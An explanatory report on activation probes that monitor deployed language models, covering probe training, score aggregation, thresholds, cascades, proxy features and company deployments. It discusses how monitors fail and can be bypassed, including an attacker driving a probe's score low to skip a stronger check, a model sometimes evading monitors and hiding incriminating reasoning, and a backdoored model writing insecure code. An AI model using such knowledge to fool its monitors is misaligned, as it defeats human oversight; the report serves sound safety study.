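# What activation monitors respond to in deployed language models

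## How a monitor that reads activations works

An activation monitor is a program that runs alongside a language model while people use it. It computes a score from numbers that the model produces internally, and a high score triggers an action, such as stopping the answer or sending the conversation to a slower, more careful check. Its main component is a probe, a small classifier that developers train to predict a label such as "harmful" or "harmless" from those numbers. AI companies use activation monitors mainly against misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and some also use them to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. The methods are recent, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that researchers still poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

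### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. The language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts the list and can draw on the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's list to predict the next token. It adds the predicted token to the text and repeats the process to write an answer.

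The token's list of numbers at a given layer is its activation at that layer. A conversation therefore produces one activation for every token at every layer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for a model built by their company, Reflection AI, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Each activation in that model holds 5,120 numbers, and the median conversation in their training data was 18,600 tokens long, so a single layer produces about 95 million numbers for a conversation of that length. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these numbers are opaque to human readers.

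Layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at a token also reflects the text before it. In the question "how do I disable it?", the activation at "it" depends on whether the conversation has been about a pop-up window or a neighbour's burglar alarm. A probe applied to a single token can therefore detect much of the earlier text, but nothing that comes after the token.

A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the same model and text could reproduce them, and they contain no facts that are missing from the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states formally that, for an observer who has everything the model took in, including any hidden instructions, the activation carries no additional information about any label. The layers put the information into a more convenient form. *Understanding intermediate layers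 using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file hold at least as much information as the picture on the screen, but a person can recognise the lion only from the picture. Similarly, later layers make information easier to use for a simple classifier, which could make little of the raw text.

### Building a probe

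Developers start by collecting examples and labeling each one 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained probes on about 70,000 prompts that the company's Claude models had generated for this purpose. Half of the prompts were attempts to get information about building biological weapons. Alfano and colleagues cut long conversations into more than a million chunks and had a language model label each chunk according to a written policy on cyber misuse.

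The developers then run these texts through the finished model, without changing it, and record the activations. They have to choose which layers to record. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, recorded one layer from the middle of Google's model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from all layers into one long list and found that probes that used fewer layers performed worse.

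The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, consists of a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation x, and a single further number b, the bias. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result, w·x + b, is the token's raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a raw score z, then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

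score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a raw score of +4 becomes 0.98, and a raw score of −3 becomes 0.05.

Training finds the weights and the bias. The computer scores the labelled examples and calculates a penalty for each one, which is −log(score) if the example is harmful and −log(1 − score) if it is harmless. A score of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 for a harmful example and 2.30 for a harmless one. The computer then shifts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many times. Kramár and colleagues went through their whole training set 1,000 times.

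The labels are the only part of this procedure that refers to harm. Training fits the weights to whatever in the activations separated the examples marked 1 from those marked 0, so the weights can also reflect any property that correlated with the labels in the training data. A score of 0.98 does not mean there is a 98% chance that a real user intends harm, because a probe trained on data that is half harmful has seen a very different mix from ordinary traffic.

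Labels often describe a whole exchange, but the probe has to score individual tokens. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to discuss weapons. Every token in that conversation is labeled 1 and every token in the other is labeled 0, so ordinary training pulls the shared paragraph's score toward 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by concentrating the penalty on the tokens that currently score highest, which lets the probe give the shared paragraph a low score with little penalty.

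Alfano and colleagues addressed the same difficulty with their chunk labels. In three matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels located harmful passages more accurately than probes trained on one label per conversation. The probes trained on one label per conversation were slightly better at identifying which conversations contained any harm.

Probes can also be nonlinear. Alfano and colleagues chose one that compresses each activation to 64 numbers and uses them to update a running memory of 128 numbers, so each score depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with a language model that has hundreds of billions.

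### From token scores to one verdict

A linear probe produces one score per token, but a monitor needs one decision per prompt or conversation, so some rule has to combine the scores. The choice of rule can reverse the decision even when the weights, activations and threshold stay the same. Suppose a text has three tokens with raw scores of −3, −2 and +4, and the monitor flags the text if the sigmoid of the combined score is above 0.5. The mean is −0.33, which the sigmoid turns into 0.42, so a monitor that uses the mean does not flag the text. The maximum is +4, which becomes 0.98, so a monitor that uses the maximum flags it.

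| Rule | Calculation | Combined raw score | After the sigmoid | Flag at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−3 − 2 + 4) / 3 | −0.33 | 0.42 | No |
| Maximum | highest of the three | 4 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Highest mean over a sliding window of two tokens | (−2 + 4) / 2 | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Attention weighting, with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | −0.3 − 0.2 + 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.94 | Yes |

The mean works badly on long inputs because, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observe, the dangerous part may be a very small fraction of the text. If ten tokens score +4 and the other 990 score −3, the mean is −2.93 and the final score is 0.05, the same to two decimals as for a text with nothing harmful in it. The maximum avoids this dilution, but a single token with an abnormally high score is enough to flag a harmless conversation, and this is more likely in longer conversations because they have more tokens.

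Averaging over a sliding window is a compromise between the two. The monitor averages the scores over a short run of neighbouring tokens, moves along by one token and repeats, then keeps the highest average. An isolated spike then matters less than a sustained run of high scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe with a window of 16 tokens for this reason. In use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running average in a fixed proportion, so the computer stores only one number between tokens.

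With attention weighting, the probe learns how much each token should count. It uses a second list of learned weights, q, to compute an importance value q·x for each token. It then raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, so the final weights add up to 1. In the three-token example, importance values of 0, 0 and 2.08 give exponentials of 1, 1 and 8, which become the weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in the table. Designers also combine these rules. Kramár and colleagues, for example, compute attention-weighted averages inside windows of ten tokens and use the highest average.

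A monitor that can interrupt the model checks the running score at every token, before the text is complete, and acts as soon as the score crosses the threshold. This amounts to taking the maximum score over time. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, the score for one harmful request starts near zero and climbs over 19 tokens until it triggers the alert.

### Thresholds and error rates

A monitor flags any case that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful, and flags 8 of the harmful ones and 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is 50 out of 9,990, or 0.5%. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful conversations it misses, is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Its flag rate, the share of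 all conversations it flags, is 58 out of 10,000, or 0.58%.

A company can measure the flag rate directly from its live traffic, but to measure the other two rates it needs labels for which conversations were harmful. When harmful traffic is rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, but the company can't tell from the flag rate how many harmful conversations the monitor missed.

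Developers set thresholds in different ways. Alfano and colleagues chose theirs so that the monitor would flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations held back from training. The same threshold flagged 5.44% of a further test set, since a rate fixed on one dataset only approximates the rate on the next. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. For hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, they counted a false alarm less than half as heavily as a missed attack. Because of these choices, two monitors with identical probes can treat users quite differently.

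An error rate also needs a stated unit, such as per check or per task. Gao calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless checks will wrongly flag 40.1% of harmless tasks with ten independent checks each (1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401). Checks within one task are seldom independent, and without that assumption the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A per-message rate is therefore not enough to predict how often a monitor will interrupt a user over a whole session.

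Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Chance would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every harmful case scores higher than every harmless one. AUROC is useful for comparing probes because it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

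A high AUROC can mislead about how well a monitor will work in use. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless conversations score below 0.5 and the other five score 0.99, while ten harmful conversations all score 0.8. Each harmful conversation outranks 95 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful conversations also flags at least 5% of the harmless ones, so a company that can tolerate flagging only 1% of harmless conversations won't catch any of the harmful ones.

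Gao found a real case of this kind when testing a probe on a small open model working as an agent. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in its data. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, so the zero is not a precise estimate, but the gap between the two figures is still clear. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues address the problem by measuring the area under the ROC curve only for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the lowest rates more weight.

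### Cost and cascades

The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to write its answer, so the only extra work is the multiplication and addition inside the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small second model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that when Anthropic used its smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cost of running the system rose by roughly 25%.

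A probe's arithmetic is only part of the overhead, since the activations also have to reach the probe and the answer may be held until the score is ready. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown on a benchmark with 64 simultaneous users. When their probe shared the processors that ran the main model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With an extra processor reserved for the probe, output fell by 0.6%.

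In a cascade, a probe screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more compute, usually a second language model that reads the conversation. The simplest version has one threshold, and the probe clears whatever scores below it and passes on the rest. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and consults the language model only for scores in between. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, the system would send the three-token text to the language model if the probe took the mean (0.42), but would flag it immediately if the probe took the maximum (0.98).

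The expected compute per harmless case is the probe's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of cases the probe passes on. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second stage uses as much as the main model, and the probe passes on 5% of cases, the total overhead is 5.1% of the main model's compute. In such a system, a flag from the probe often only sends the case to the second stage, and the user may never notice. In Anthropic's trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic onward, while the full system marked only 0.05% for refusal. Published flag rates are comparable only when they refer to the same stage.

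A cascade sometimes outperforms the strongest monitor in it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this in their tests and think it happens because the two stages make different mistakes, so the probe screens out many cases that the larger model would have wrongly flagged. They also warn that an attacker who can get the probe to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence will bypass the stronger model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade for the company's internal monitoring, with activation probes at "layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a response by people.

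### Monitors that read text

A text classifier takes the written conversation as input and has no access to the activations of the model it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes two such classifiers, one that screens what the user writes and one that screens the model's output as it appears. Both were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A text classifier can guard any model whose text is available to it, but a probe works only with the model it was built for, because each of its weights corresponds to a specific number in that model's activations. Running a probe also requires access to those activations.

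Other monitors read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. They can catch a plan before the model acts on it, but only if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI concludes that auditing needs techniques that go beyond written reasoning. Probes are an obvious candidate because they do not depend on what the model writes down, but the findings about Astra are not evidence that probes would catch what the other monitors missed.

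### From research tool to safeguard

Researchers first used linear probes to study neural networks. Alain and Bengio fitted them to every layer of image-recognition networks to see how easily a simple classifier could sort the images at each stage, and found that it became easier with depth. They compared probes to thermometers and made sure that the probes did not affect the network. In 2024 and 2025, researchers began to treat probes as safeguards. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple probe on middle-layer activations could detect when a model was about to write insecure code, which it had been deliberately trained to do under certain conditions. Anthropic suggested that later versions of the probe might form part of a system for controlling AI. A workshop paper of the same year, *Activation Monitoring*, proposed probes as a second line of defence for deployed models, because they were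 competitive with text classifiers and made different errors. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) listed probing as one of two common ways to monitor an AI system, the other being to ask a language model. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported that Google had put probes for cyber misuse into the versions of Gemini that the public uses.

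## What it means to say that a monitor responds to something

People describe activation monitors as responding to harm, malicious intent or deception. "Responding to" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Two terms help distinguish these meanings. The target is the property that developers want a monitor to detect. A proxy is a different property that correlates with the target in the training data, so a probe may learn the proxy instead.

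### Four meanings of "responds to"

The weakest claim is that a property is decodable, meaning that some classifier can predict it from the activations. This is a fact about the activations, so it applies equally to every monitor built on them. Topic, language, politeness and verb tense may all be decodable from the same activations as harm, even if a given probe gives them no weight.

A probe's score is correlated with a property in a collection of texts if the score tends to be higher when the property is present. AUROC measures how well the score ranks texts with the property above texts without it, and the result depends on the collection. For example, a cyber misuse probe's score might rise with the amount of code across general chats but be unrelated to it across conversations with programmers.

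A monitor's score is sensitive to a property if changing only that property changes the score. Researchers test for this by editing a text, for example by replacing "he" with "she" throughout, and comparing the scores before and after.

Finally, the language model uses a property if it would behave differently without that information. A probe's score can't show whether it does, because the probe only reads the model's activations and the model never receives the result.

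*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that a probe's scores can correlate closely with its target and still be sensitive to something else. Klein trained linear probes to predict whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using training data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. On one model, nine probes were statistically tied for the best AUROC, at about 0.97. Klein then compared reviews with versions in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. These edits moved the nine "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between reviews with good and bad service. The best probes also reacted fully to edits of the service opinion, so showing that a monitor reacts to its target does not rule out a strong reaction to something else.

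### From a good test score to a trustworthy alarm

A company that trusts an alarm because the probe did well in tests is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The probe separates the labelled examples.
2. The labels match the target.
3. No proxy separates the examples equally well.
4. What the probe learned still holds in use.

Therefore, an alarm means that the target is present.

Test results directly measure only whether the probe separates the examples, and even that result can be misleading if the developers test on their training data, because a linear probe with 5,120 weights and a bias can perfectly separate almost any 5,121 examples, however arbitrary the labels. On new examples, a probe can have a high AUROC and still fail at the chosen threshold, as happened in Gao's test.

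Labels don't match the target when they record something easier to judge. For example, the chunk labels that Alfano and colleagues used record a language model's reading of a policy. If the target is the user's intent, labels based on the text alone can't always be right, because a security tester and a criminal may send the same prompt. A standard test won't reveal this mismatch, since the test examples are usually labeled the same way. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) makes the related point that a finite dataset represents its task only imperfectly.

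A proxy can be anything that happened to differ between the two groups of examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. For example, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that input format alone was enough to perfectly separate what looked like different kinds of reasoning. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites probes for malicious inputs that had learned trigger words, even though they scored above 98% on familiar data.

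A probe may also stop working when the text or the model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes harm probes for four models. Their AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest, the dataset their training examples came from, but between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench, which other people wrote using a different method. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

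Even the text around a task can affect a probe's direction, which is in effect its list of weights. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares directions meant to distinguish tests of a model from real use. Two directions obtained with the same surrounding text but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. With different surrounding text, the similarity was 0.37.

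A proxy causes errors only where it differs from the target, so changes in the data can change how many errors it causes. If everyone who mentioned explosives intended harm and nobody else did, a probe for explosives would raise correct alarms. Ordinary traffic is unlikely to fit that pattern, and attackers can deliberately avoid the proxy.

Even if all four premises hold, "means" is too strong when harm is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, just 8 of the monitor's 58 flags were correct.

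### A worked example: explosives and harm

Suppose every harmful prompt in the training data asks how to build a bomb, while the harmless ones ask for recipes and travel tips and never mention explosives. A probe that scores texts only on whether they mention explosives would rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one, giving it an AUROC of 1.0. It would get the same result on new prompts collected in the same way.

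A crossed set is a test set in which topic and harm vary independently. Here it has equal numbers of four kinds of prompt:

| | Mentions explosives | Does not mention explosives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How to build a pipe bomb | How to poison a neighbour's dog |
| Harmless | How quarries blast rock safely | How to make lentil soup |

If we draw one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, a quarter of the time only the harmful one mentions explosives, so it scores higher. In another quarter of cases only the harmless one does, and the ranking is wrong. The remaining half are ties, each of which counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5, which is chance. With a threshold between the two possible scores, the monitor flags half of the harmless prompts, including the one about quarries, and misses half of the harmful ones, including the one about poison.

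Real probes are more likely to mix the target and the proxy. Let H be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 for a prompt that mentions explosives and 0 otherwise. All four scores below are perfect on the training data:

| Score | AUROC in training | AUROC on the crossed set | Change when only the mention of explosives is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| H + 0.5E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
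| H + E | 1.0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Klein uses a score like H + 0.5E to show that a monitor can have a perfect AUROC and still depend on a proxy. H is 1 for harmful prompts, E is 1 for prompts about explosives, and both are otherwise 0. Every harmful prompt scores at least 1 and every harmless prompt at most 0.5, so the score separates them perfectly. But harmless prompts about explosives are closer to the threshold than other harmless prompts. Because real scores also vary for many other reasons, these prompts would be more likely to cause false alarms.

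Ordinary training tends to produce mixtures of this kind. Suppose harm (H) and explosives (E) each appear in the activations as a number that is +1 when the property is present and −1 when it is absent. If the two are always present or absent together in training, the examples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A boundary based on harm alone is at distance 1 from each example, while one that weights both numbers equally is at distance √2. A training method that maximizes this distance will therefore weight them equally, giving the score H + E.

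Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the classifier with the widest margin between classes can give weight to other features even if the target's own features separate the examples perfectly. It does so whenever those other features also separate the examples nearest the boundary. The usual training of a linear probe approaches this classifier if the examples are separable and training runs long enough. A weaker proxy can therefore distort the probe's score, so it is not enough to rule out proxies that separate the whole dataset as well as the target does.

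Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a real crossed set. Earlier studies had trained probes to detect whether a prompt was a test of the model or a genuine request, but the tests were mostly formal benchmark questions and the requests mostly casual chat. Devbunova trained a probe on this usual contrast, with prompts of matched length, and then varied purpose and format separately. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

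| Training data | Tests in benchmark format | Tests in casual format | Requests in casual format | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned almost nothing but the format. Training on all four combinations largely fixed this, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the figures. The casual "tests" were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, and the second probe was tested on prompts from the same four sources it was trained on, so it may partly have learned to recognise the sources.

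A proxy doesn't need a natural connection with the target. In the Amazon reviews that Klein used, words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Klein selected training data in which these words coincided with negative reviews 90% of the time. Adding or removing a first-person reference then typically moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap between the classes. Negation is naturally more common in negative reviews, but it had a smaller effect (5% to 6%) under the same conditions. Training on balanced data removed most of the systematic effect in both cases.

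### Why "content or model state?" is not a simple choice

The activations of a model with fixed weights depend only on the text of the conversation. Randomness in the model's choice of words affects later activations only by changing that text. Any state of the model that a monitor detects, such as alarm or role-play, is therefore a product of the text.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost certainly produce different activations at the last token in standard language models. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. The activations thus preserve the prompt's full content, and no probe result can show that a score depends on information about a state rather than information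 about the text.

Content can, however, affect the score through a state. A description of a bomb attack might produce an activation pattern that accompanies alarm, and the probe might give weight to that pattern. The score would then respond both to the content and to alarm.

To tell whether a monitor responds to harmful content or to alarm, researchers can compare its scores on texts that have one without the other. A dry laboratory protocol for a nerve agent has harmful content but might produce little alarm. A frantic message from a parent who has lost a child in a shopping centre has no harmful content but might produce a lot of alarm. If the parent's message scores high and the protocol scores low, the monitor follows alarm, and it will flag harmless texts and miss harmful ones. A similar comparison can separate role-play from harmful content, using a fictional villain who makes small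 talk and an ordinary assistant who explains how to make a weapon. Researchers can also keep the text fixed and steer the activations directly.

Some studies compare a probe with a simple classifier that reads only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for a model's decisions about whether to intervene. Before the model reasoned, probes were only modestly better than a classifier based on the words of the prompt. After it reasoned, they were much better. This suggests that the decision formed during the reasoning. It does not show whether the probes responded to the model's state or to the content of the text, because the reasoning is also text and the classifier saw only the prompt.

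### What earlier research on probes established

Before probes became safeguards, researchers mainly used them to study what language models represent about grammar. They soon had to ask whether a successful probe revealed something about the model or had learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

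A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high score on the real task is therefore weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar, because the network could have reached it largely by memorising.

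In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that a model representing a property and a probe having learned the task are the same in terms of information, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe. This view is more natural for a safeguard, since a company needs correct alarms and has little reason to care whether the language model or the probe contributed more to them.

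Control tasks only partly carry over to safeguards. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Words recur, so a probe can memorise their labels and reuse them, but most prompts occur only once. If developers gave every prompt its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new prompts, and the comparison would be uninformative.

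High selectivity also doesn't rule out proxies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the activations encode the target property. The explosives probe is a counterexample. It would do far better on the real labels than on random ones because mentions of explosives can be decoded from the activations, but it still wouldn't be detecting harm.

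*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variant that is more useful here. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between activations and labels. On average, the real probes beat these controls by 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another.

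For a misuse probe, developers could shuffle the harm labels within each topic. In the explosives example, every prompt about explosives is harmful, so shuffling would leave the labels unchanged and the probe would do no better than its control. This would expose the problem only if the developers had thought of topic as a possible proxy.

The other main lesson is that a probe can decode information that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet in one type of model a probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations that the models started with.

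Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses information by removing it from the final activations of BERT, another early language model. They trained linear probes for a property, deleted the directions the probes found, and repeated this until no linear probe beat simple guessing. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but deleting this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut it from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so only part of the drop to 12% is due to the part-of-speech information. Deleting a single direction is a much weaker test, because a newly trained probe then recovers the original accuracy, as Jiang (2026) found in *Refit the Probe*.

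A probe closer to safety work shows a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on a Google model while the model followed instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. The study split the model's activations into thousands of components. About 12% of the components most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared components changed up to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

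How much this gap matters depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A misuse monitor can work well even if the model doesn't use the information, because its target is a property of the conversation, such as whether a request is dangerous. The gap is more serious for a monitor of the model's own deception, because the score might be high when the conversation is about lying, even if the model is answering honestly.

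## The monitors companies run and what they were trained to flag

Most of the activation monitors that companies have publicly described look for misuse by users. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run cascades that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers. OpenAI added activation monitors to two of its public models in July 2026, and it also monitors its own AI agents for misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic announced probes for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6, but its detailed publications are about a different monitor, which guards against the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

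### From written rules to labels

Anthropic's labels start from a plain-language list of what its model may and may not help with, which the company calls a constitution. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. Language models then write examples of both allowed and prohibited content, so Anthropic knows each example's intended label in advance and doesn't have to search real conversations for dangerous ones.

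In their 2025 work on monitors that need little compute, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues labelled only prompts, and their probes were given no part of the model's reply. A label of 1 meant that the prompt broke the rules, usually because it was an attempt to get information about biological weapons. The rules also forbade teaching the model new ciphers, so a prompt could be labelled 1 without seeking such information.

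Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead gave one label to each exchange (the user's request and the model's reply), because a reply can look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request. A label of 1 means the exchange contains harmful content that calls for a refusal. For their main experiments, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 as a text classifier, had it score every exchange between 0 and 1, and trained the probe to reproduce those scores rather than the original labels. Probes trained on the original labels did about as well.

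Several steps therefore separate the label from actual harm. People write rules, a language model writes examples based on them, and another model may then grade the examples. A probe can pick up any regularity that these steps introduce, such as words that the model writing the dangerous requests uses often. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not test for this. They found that using more than about a quarter of their examples did not improve the probe, and they suggest that data closer to real traffic might produce better classifiers.

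### From one label to a score for every token

Anthropic uses smoothing and a weighted penalty to train a token-by-token probe on labels that describe whole exchanges.

The training program smooths the scores with the 16-token sliding average described earlier before it calculates any penalty. If one token scores +12 and the fifteen around it each score −3, the average is −2.06, which the sigmoid turns into 0.11. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score +2 give 0.88.

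The weighted penalty determines how much each position in the exchange counts during training. If z is the averaged raw score at a position, its weight is

weight = e^(z/τ) / (sum of e^(z/τ) over all positions)

The temperature τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. A very small τ puts all the weight on the single highest score, and a very large one weights all positions equally. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used τ = 1.

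Suppose an exchange has only three averaged scores, −3, −2 and +4. Their weights are then 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, and the total penalty depends on the label as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is penalized very little for low scores on the first two positions, which may well be harmless. The penalty for the one confident alarm, if the exchange is harmless, is nearly three times what it would be with equal weights. The developers wanted a severe penalty for false alarms because a single alarm in live use blocks the rest of the reply. They decided against weighting positions by the score's absolute value, because that would have penalized the probe for confidently scoring a harmless opening as harmless when the exchange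 later turned harmful.

This method does not determine what the probe learns to recognise. Nobody marks the passage that made an exchange harmful, so training teaches the probe to respond to whichever passages best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Those passages could contain the dangerous instructions, or only a technical term that appears mostly in harmful examples.

The probe also has many inputs because it reads every layer. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, it has 188,416 weights.

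### Tests on recorded attacks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get CBRN information from a model. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT exchanges, and then measured how often a harmful answer got through.

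The probe that read all layers let through about 1.4%. The smoothing and the weighted penalty each helped on their own, and using both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens reduced performance. The full probe caught more attacks than a text classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. It caught nearly as many as a classifier built from Haiku 4.5.

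These comparisons hold the refusal rate on general chat constant, so they are weak evidence of how often a probe would flag chemists or biologists. In the one relevant result, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give no figure for the difference. The extra flags could mean that the score partly tracks scientific subject matter, or that harmless and harmful science are hard to tell apart and a linear probe is worse at distinguishing them than a language model.

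The 2025 tests leave a similar gap. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included OR-Bench among their harmless prompts. Its prompts often sound dangerous but do not focus on CBRN weapons, so a probe could score well against them just by recognising weapons biology as a subject. About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts were included because a text classifier had labelled the model's reply harmful, so the test labels partly reflect another classifier's output. On this data, the best probes performed between a text classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model and one that used 9%.

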